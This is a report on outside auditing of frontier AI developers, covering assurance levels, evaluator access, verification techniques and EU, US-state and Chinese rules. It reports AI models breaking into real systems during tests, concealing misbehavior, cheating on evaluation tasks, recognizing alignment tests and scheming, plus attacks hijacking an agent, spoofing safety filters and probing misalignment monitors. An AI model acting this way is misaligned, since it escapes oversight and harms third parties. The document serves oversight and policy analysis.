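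| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; any process, decision or relevant employee; internal safety messages | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this for several independent teams, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

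The biological-weapons claim shows what each level adds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees a consensus emerging on thresholds for help to non-experts, so many developers need to make some version of this claim. Suppose a developer concedes that its model could help someone with basic technical training, but claims that its safeguards make the release safe enough.

At AAL-1, a small team might have three weeks to put its own secret virology questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, try to get past the filters on the finished product, and read the developer's description of its safeguards. It could discover that an ordinary jailbreak works, or that the description contradicts the developer's own policy. A favorable conclusion would be something like "in three weeks of testing through an interface, we found no easy way to get dangerous help." The team could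 easily miss a jailbreak that takes months to develop. It would also have to trust what the developer says about who gets looser filters and how well the weights are protected.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They would rerun a sample of the developer's virology tests to see whether they get the same scores, and use information from inside the model to look for sandbagging. They would also check the safety case, compare the tested model with the one customers use, and ask staff whether anyone had objected to the release. These checks could reveal that the developer was careless, didn't follow one of its own rules, or published only its best results.

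The weakness of AAL-2 is that auditors see only samples. Suppose a developer has 1,000 records of virology tests, and ten of them show staff discarding a bad result. An auditor who reads 50 records at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and one who reads 200 has about an 89% chance. Both figures assume that the developer handed over all 1,000 records. A developer that wanted to deceive its auditors could leave out the ten, or never mention that it had trained another model on biology.

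At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything, and they stay for years. They could search all the training data for dangerous material, test every model for knowledge of pathogens, and check how the company vets customers who get looser filters. If the company relaxed a filter, automated monitoring would alert the auditors, and their approval would lapse until they reviewed the change. They would probably detect most attempts at concealment. But they would still be assuming that nobody had tampered with the monitoring or the chips it runs on, so a very skeptical outsider might not rely on them when the stakes are extremely high.

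AAL-4 is for situations where even that outsider has to be convinced, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would check each other's work, inspect data centers without warning, and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. They could detect a small secret copy of the model running without its biology filters. They could still be fooled by tricks that nobody has thought of or by unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

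No level of access can show an auditor whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. Epoch AI suggests that finding out probably requires studies in which people attempt physical tasks.

Brundage and colleagues admit that the cost estimates are very rough. Even several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money alone is a weak objection. Expert time is harder to find. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that has no match. The costs would also fall unfairly on careful companies, while careless ones avoided them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

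### Did AAL-2 arrive by mid-2026?

The forecast for AAL-2 depended on investment in ways of protecting trade secrets and in standard methods. It was too optimistic, judging by the published evidence.

METR's work inside two companies was probably the nearest thing to an AAL-2 assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The investigation at OpenAI in July and August included six days on site. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The two assessments reached internal systems that outsiders rarely see, but neither lasted for months or covered the company broadly, both of which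 AAL-2 requires.

There was also no standard for a rigorous audit as of September, Krywko reported. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI, the research institute that led the work on assurance levels, planned pilot audits but was not trying to become an auditor itself. In the forecast's defense, it was about when such audits would be possible, and companies may not have asked for one. Even so, the lack of agreed methods makes it hard to call AAL-2 ready.

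Scrutiny deeper than AAL-2 may come from embedded assessments, which the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host. In these, outside evaluators get much the same access as employees, usually in the company's offices. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend making the assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. However, the paper concentrates on how companies manage the AI they use internally, so such an assessment might never examine the filters meant to stop a customer from making a weapon.

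Evaluators who work in a company's offices are likely to come across secrets that have nothing to do with their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before they join a competitor. On-site work can still be more secure than remote access, because sensitive systems stay behind the company's physical controls.

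There is less agreement about what evaluators may publish. Anthropic wants to keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not findings that are merely unfavorable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right at the outset has already "lost the game in terms of safety." Charnock and colleagues would allow a narrow right to redact, but have the evaluator state whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as is established practice in financial auditing.

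### Checking claims without trusting either side

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder to reach because auditors have to know that they are seeing everything important. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. The company also has to trust the auditors with its secrets. Background checks and dividing sensitive information among several auditors help, but researchers are also working on technical methods that would require less trust on both sides.

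A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer puts in a model, the evaluator puts in test questions, and only the agreed results come out. If the enclave works, it can show that the agreed test ran without either side seeing the other's material. Enclaves would suit biological tests well, because the developer couldn't train on the questions and dangerous answer keys would stay secret. The results are reliable only if the chip is secure and the developer put in the right model.

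OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested its version of this method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips. They used only small models that weren't in commercial service. Brundage and colleagues say the technique must become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models.

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check what a distant chip is doing. The chip produces a statement about its identity, settings and current state, and signs it with a secret key. A valid signature proves the statement came from a device holding that key. The method assumes nobody has copied the key or altered the chip, which is why AAL-4 includes taking sample chips apart. It also reveals nothing about chips the auditor doesn't know exist. In January 2026, attestation across a whole AI company was still a research goal.

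An auditor also needs to know that the tested model is the one customers get. The auditor can send both models the same prompts and compare the answers statistically. If a substitute would give a noticeably different answer to 1 prompt in 100, 300 prompts would expose it about 95% of the time. This assumes the company can't recognize the auditor's prompts and send them to the tested model.

A stricter approach uses a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any of them changes. Matching fingerprints mean the weights are identical, as long as the auditor can trust the machine that calculated them. Neither approach helps much if the company leaves the weights alone and weakens a filter. Brundage and colleagues found little research on whether outsiders could reliably detect such changes, and described the statistical methods as emerging, with limits that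 were not yet well understood.

Tamper-evident logs use similar fingerprints to protect records. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the auditor regularly takes away a copy of the latest fingerprint, the company can't rewrite earlier entries without the auditor noticing. For the weapons claim, such a log could show whether anyone had switched off the biology filters since the launch, provided the system recorded any such change accurately. Company-wide logging of this kind is part of AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January.

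Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could protect secrets further by letting a company prove that a statement about its system is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have been developing such proofs for properties such as privacy and fairness, but they still require too much computation for practical use at scale. A proof also covers only the exact statement the parties chose, so a claim such as "the model does not help novices" would first have to be turned into something a computer can calculate.

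An auditor can also look for hidden models through compute accounting, because training a large model takes many chips. The auditor adds up how much computing a company's chips could have done and compares it with the work the company has declared. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If the declared work accounts for 97% of them, the remaining 3% could run 3,000 chips for the whole month. Any secret training run in that month could have used no more than this, provided the auditor knows about every chip, including rented ones, and the usage records are accurate.

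A related technique, proof of training, aims to confirm that a declared training run produced the model. Brundage and colleagues list it among methods that still need research and pilots, and they call compute accounting itself technically challenging. At the lower assurance levels, auditors will probably have to trust a company's figures.

Even an auditor who accounted for chip-hours to within 1% would miss many things that matter for biological weapons. Fine-tuning an existing model on dangerous material using eight chips for a day would take 192 chip-hours, less than 0.0003% of the month's total. An employee is more likely than an accountant to notice a run that small, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues also propose paying rewards to whistleblowers.

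## Who does the outside checking now, and what have they found?

Most of these technical methods aren't ready, so outside checkers still depend on what a developer agrees to show them. Private evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research do much of the checking. Governments have their own testers, mainly AISI in Britain and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In 2025, two rival developers also tested each other's models.

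| | Private evaluators | State institutes | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The developer, unless the weights are public | The developer, mostly under voluntary agreements | Each company, to the other |
| Who pays | Donors or clients; developers often supply free use of their models | Taxpayers | Each company, for its own tests |
| How long testing lasts | Often about two weeks, but up to eleven inside a company | From a few days to repeated tests over months | A few weeks |
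| Who controls publication | Often the developer, through rights to edit, redact or veto | The institute for its own reports, the developer for its system card | Each company, for its own findings |

METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments and model evaluations, though it accepts access to models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, as its *Updates* reported in August 2026. It has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement. Developers cannot veto reports on such tests, but METR can run the tests only after a model's release, and it learns little about how the company works.

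Commercial evaluators have closer ties to the companies they check. Anthropic says it uses outside partners for cyber tests because they provide independent assessments and more varied environments than it could build alone. One such partner, Irregular, built the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's break-ins. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reports that Irregular is conducting its own investigation, which may well produce useful findings but is not independent.

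Publication terms vary between evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In October, Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review, though it removed nothing. METR had better terms by November, when Anthropic could still redact non-public information but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

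### Right conclusions, weak arguments

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest public series of outside checks on one developer's arguments. In the first, METR (2025) examined a "sabotage risk report", in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, as well as non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees.

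METR agreed that the risk was low and thought the redactions were justified. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought the model might be capable of simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal. The reviewers also had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith. Their methods would not have worked on a company trying to game the review.

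In March, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again found several supporting claims weak. It worried that the model had recognized Anthropic's alignment tests, and knew of some mild misbehavior that those tests had missed.

METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that kind of evidence before a release. The evidence was also less complete than it seemed. An early version of the same model had broken into real systems during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August.

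METR (2026) was harsher in May about Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Such criticism matters even when the reviewer thinks the conclusion is probably right, because developers reuse these arguments for more capable models. If the argument is weak, they may keep reaching the same conclusion after it has stopped being true.

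Outsiders can also review an experiment's design before a release. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, which it could not filter or withdraw after release. It first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this version did not reach its High level. METR and other outside experts reviewed the method and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. Reviewing a design takes far fewer resources than repeating the training, but the reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI to run the experiment properly. METR published its summary in October, eleven weeks after the release.

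### What government testers found

The clearest cases of developers fixing faults come from accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with instructions that hijacked the agent could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

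AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to unreleased prototypes and to versions of the models that didn't refuse requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The two institutes also tested Anthropic's filters before it deployed them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One of their attacks inserted a false statement that a human had already reviewed the conversation. Another led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

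These repairs are good evidence that outside testing can make a product safer, but weaker evidence of how safe the product was afterwards, because the companies chose which faults to describe.

Government tests can also confirm a developer's own worrying findings. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network, called Zero Energy, that the institute built for the tests. Earlier exercises of this kind usually contained a planted weakness, but Zero Energy had no intended way in, and its design had undergone a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, completed 11 before a technical problem stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

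If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. That fits OpenAI's decision to rate the model Critical for cybersecurity. The result does not show what a customer could do with the product, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI published the results on December 1, two weeks after the model's release.

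### When rivals tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both relaxed some of their filters for the tests and published their findings in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

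A rival developer has the staff and computing power that most evaluators lack, and it has no reason to overlook a competitor's faults, though it may soften its criticism if the competitor is about to publish a report on the rival's models. Timing is a bigger problem, because the exchange covered models that were already public, and a developer would understandably be reluctant to show a competitor its next model months before launch.

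### The check on GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is probably the best-documented outside evaluation of a single model from late 2026. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. It used written questions and long tasks for agents, measured refusals, and had virologists question the model by hand.

The model scored about 61% on a difficult set of virology questions, about three points better than GPT-6 Astra. Experts scored 21.6%. On the task about evading DNA suppliers' screening, a version without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly worse than its predecessor's 72.8%. SecureBio concluded that the model was highly capable but not a clear step up in biology.

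The important finding was that, with the biological filters off, the early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests in the screening task. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user could perhaps have applied that help to the dangerous sequence. The model's own refusals matter even with filters in place, because a jailbreak might get past the filters, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users.

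SecureBio's early report gave OpenAI 18 days to fix the fault before launch. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13. If the testers had got access only a few days before launch, OpenAI would have had little time to fix it.

### From ten days to eleven weeks

METR's checks of Anthropic's models before release are usually more limited. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access through an interface. Most of the evidence therefore came from Anthropic. The summary of METR's work on Mythos 5.2 appeared on release day, November 9, but METR (2026) had written its observations about an early snapshot of the model on September 23. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

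A developer can easily make an outside check sound more thorough than it was. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks over ten business days. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model was far from replacing its researchers and wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That sentence may be accurate, but a reader could take it to mean that an outside group had verified Anthropic's judgement.

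METR had much better access from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

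The estimate is based partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, it got a figure of 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in its private report, which gave a central estimate of just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a doubling, so the public statement left out uncertainty that was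 relevant to whether the company had reached it.

But readers can't check METR's conclusion for themselves. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a particular answer.

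Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It is unclear whether METR's work influenced the decision.

### METR's investigation of the Claude break-ins

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on July 30, it promised to give METR access to all the transcripts and let it run the models. By September 9 the two had signed an agreement, which Anthropic described in its longer account. The agreement also lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

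The investigation covers all four incidents, including the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has not yet studied as closely as the others. It does not appear to cover Mythos 5's unauthorized actions during AISI's tests. Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts of those actions itself.

These terms address two weaknesses in Anthropic's account. The company relied on Claude to search its transcripts, so a separate search could find incidents that Claude missed. Anthropic also changed its explanation for the models' behavior, and people with no stake in the answer can test the new one by rerunning the models. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can already examine part of the evidence.

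METR appears to have published no findings about Anthropic by early December. Eight weeks of work starting on September 9 would have ended on November 4, but METR may have started later or extended the work. On December 5, METR's home page featured its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident but nothing comparable about Anthropic. The only detailed explanation of the Claude break-ins so far is Anthropic's own.

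METR's investigation at OpenAI was also unpaid and took much less time. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Full access to transcripts is therefore not enough if some of them are false.

### Where the checkers fall short

METR has had trouble making tests that are hard enough. It often measures a model by its "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and its time horizon estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated that cheating.

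| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying on long-term trends and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR (2026) had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR deserves credit for saying so, but when an evaluator runs out of difficult tests, its conclusions depend more on information from the developer.

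METR was probably also too generous to OpenAI in that June evaluation. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model concealed misbehavior. METR took this as a sign that the company would also catch something worse, partly because of its extensive internal monitoring. Less than a month later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its leaders had failed to recognize the early signs. METR's reasoning had some merit, since a company that detects small problems is more likely to detect large ones. But METR could judge the monitoring only by what OpenAI shared, and it acknowledged at the time that checking for hidden misalignment requires deep access to internal systems.

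Evaluators with deeper access have since tested this kind of monitoring directly. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Evaluators can create risks too. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and they later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model that has no safeguards would be an attractive target. AISI and Irregular have both run tests in which models attacked real systems.

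### Shared standards

Evaluators have begun to agree on how to report their work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for independent evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 for transparent independent assessments. SecureBio aims to follow it, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra compares its assessment with the standard. SecureBio made this comparison itself, but readers can at least see the conditions under which it worked.

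In July, METR set out the questions that an investigation of a misalignment incident should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. It also now has a general approach to being transparent about redactions, which it applied to its November reports on Anthropic.

Common terms would strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations. If only some evaluators insist on disclosing redactions, a developer can hire one that doesn't. If all of them insist, the developer has to accept the condition or go without a respected outside check. But a voluntary standard for evaluators cannot force a developer to share its files, and it does not guarantee that the tests were sound.

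### Has an outside check ever stopped a release?

No independent evaluator is publicly known to have stopped or delayed the release of a frontier model. Apollo Research came closest in 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May. SecureBio's finding led to a change in GPT-6.2 Astra, but no known change to its launch date. Companies may have postponed launches without saying so.

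An outside finding helped interrupt access to a model after release. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which the company called a narrow problem.

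The order followed a report by Amazon, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it was Anthropic's business partner rather than an independent evaluator. The government lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request may have delayed wider access, but it is unclear whether an outside test prompted it.

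## Which laws in Europe, China and the American states require checks before release?

Nearly all of these outside checks were voluntary, and evaluators got only the access they could negotiate. The European Union, California, New York and China have each passed rules that impose duties before release. Only the European rules come close to requiring an independent test for catastrophic dangers, and that provision is in a code that developers can choose not to sign.

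| | European Union | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers does it cover? | Those offering the most capable models in the EU | Those training the largest models, with most duties only for big companies | Much the same, from January 1, 2027 | Those offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| What must exist before release? | Evaluations and a risk assessment; for signatories of the code, also a report for the regulator | A published safety framework and a transparency report | Much the same | A security assessment and a completed filing |
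| Must an outsider check it? | Usually, for signatories | No | No | Yes, the state |
| Who can demand evidence? | The European Commission | The attorney general, through ordinary investigations | The attorney general, and a new state office that oversees the law | The internet regulator and other agencies |
| Who can block or withdraw a model? | The European Commission | Nobody, under this law | Nobody, under this law | The same agencies |

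### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and even if the model is free.

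The main provision, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an introductory note to the Act, calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A developer could therefore argue that its own tests are enough.

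Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Today's leading models came out later, so the grace period doesn't apply to them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further on outside testing than the Act does. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet their legal duties, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A European Commission list (2025) shows that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on testing. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

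Signatories of the Code must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before release they must evaluate the model for each, estimate the risk and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but the Code doesn't require anyone else's approval.

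They must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, they must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. They must also include all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples can help an official understand how a test worked, but they are a weak check on whether the developer reported it honestly. If ten of 1,000 records are damaging, a random sample of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should when a release depends on the result.

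### When a signatory needs an outside evaluator

An early draft of the Code called for independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. As The Decoder noted at the time, the Act did not require such testing. The final Code still requires qualified independent evaluators, now chosen by the developer, to test the model for each systemic risk alongside the developer's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

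A developer can skip the outside test for a particular danger if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The earlier model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

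This exception saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but it could also remove a useful check. SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was not a clear step up in biology from its predecessor, and OpenAI could perhaps have used this to argue that the model needed no outside biology test. But in its test, SecureBio also found that an early version almost never refused requests about evading DNA screening. A developer that relied on capability benchmarks could have missed this, and only differences the developer knows about prevent it from using the exception.

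The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The rule is practical, because there are few evaluators and a release shouldn't depend entirely on their schedules. But the developer can still release the model without any outside test, and the Code doesn't specify how much larger its safety margin should be.

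The Code lists three qualifications for evaluators: expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. In June 2026, almost a year after the Code was published, the AI Office was still developing requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to an online workshop on the subject.

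### What counts as adequate access

Under the European Commission's Code, evaluators should get adequate model access, information, time, computing power and engineering support. Where appropriate, this includes access to a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and its activations and gradients. Evaluators should also get relevant training data and past test results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to test for most dangers with most methods.

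Evaluators have recently often had fewer than 20 days. SecureBio had about 16 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, and METR had ten with several of Anthropic's models. That doesn't prove that either developer broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example and other evaluators may have had longer. The words "as appropriate" give developers similar leeway to withhold activations or gradients. An outsider who didn't know what a developer had withheld would find it hard to show that the developer had misjudged what was appropriate.

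Evaluators have firmer protection after a release than before it. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. METR had weaker terms in June, when OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. But the limit on delays is in the rules for monitoring models already on the market, so it may not help an evaluator who finds a problem the week before launch.

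### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to compel developers to cooperate, where before it could only engage with them informally. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't show whether it is complying, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. Independent experts can be appointed to carry out the evaluation.

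The European Commission can demand broader access than most private evaluators have ever had. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and allows any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which would make it harder for the company to recognize their questions and prepare for them. When it chooses experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months.

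These powers would have been useful in the spring. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. Today, a developer that refused such access could be fined for refusing, even if its model turned out to be safe.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Developers can be fined for breaking the Act, withholding information, supplying misleading information or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

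The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, under *Article 93* of the AI Act. In urgent cases, it can order temporary measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Such an order requires both initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

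A European regulator can therefore stop a release, but only if it learns of the danger in time. Developers don't have to wait while the AI Office tests a model, so an official who first learns of a problem from the Model Report may have very little time to act. A recall is also of limited use if the weights are public.

### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

On September 1, the European Commission announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Its first formal requests concerned security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

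OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's break-ins, Euronews reported in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a summary of the report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

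The companies' best defense may be that the Act doesn't apply. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product is put on the market or into service. In his view, experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release.

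The Commission holds that the duties last for a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its main training run. The Act gives some support for this view because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development and to evaluate the model before its first release.

But these provisions don't settle the dispute. The Act could require a company to have good test results by launch day without regulating how it ran the tests. On that reading, a developer that skipped its biology tests would break the Act when it released the model, but one whose cyber test damaged another company's servers might not. Other laws, such as those on computer crime or liability, might still apply.

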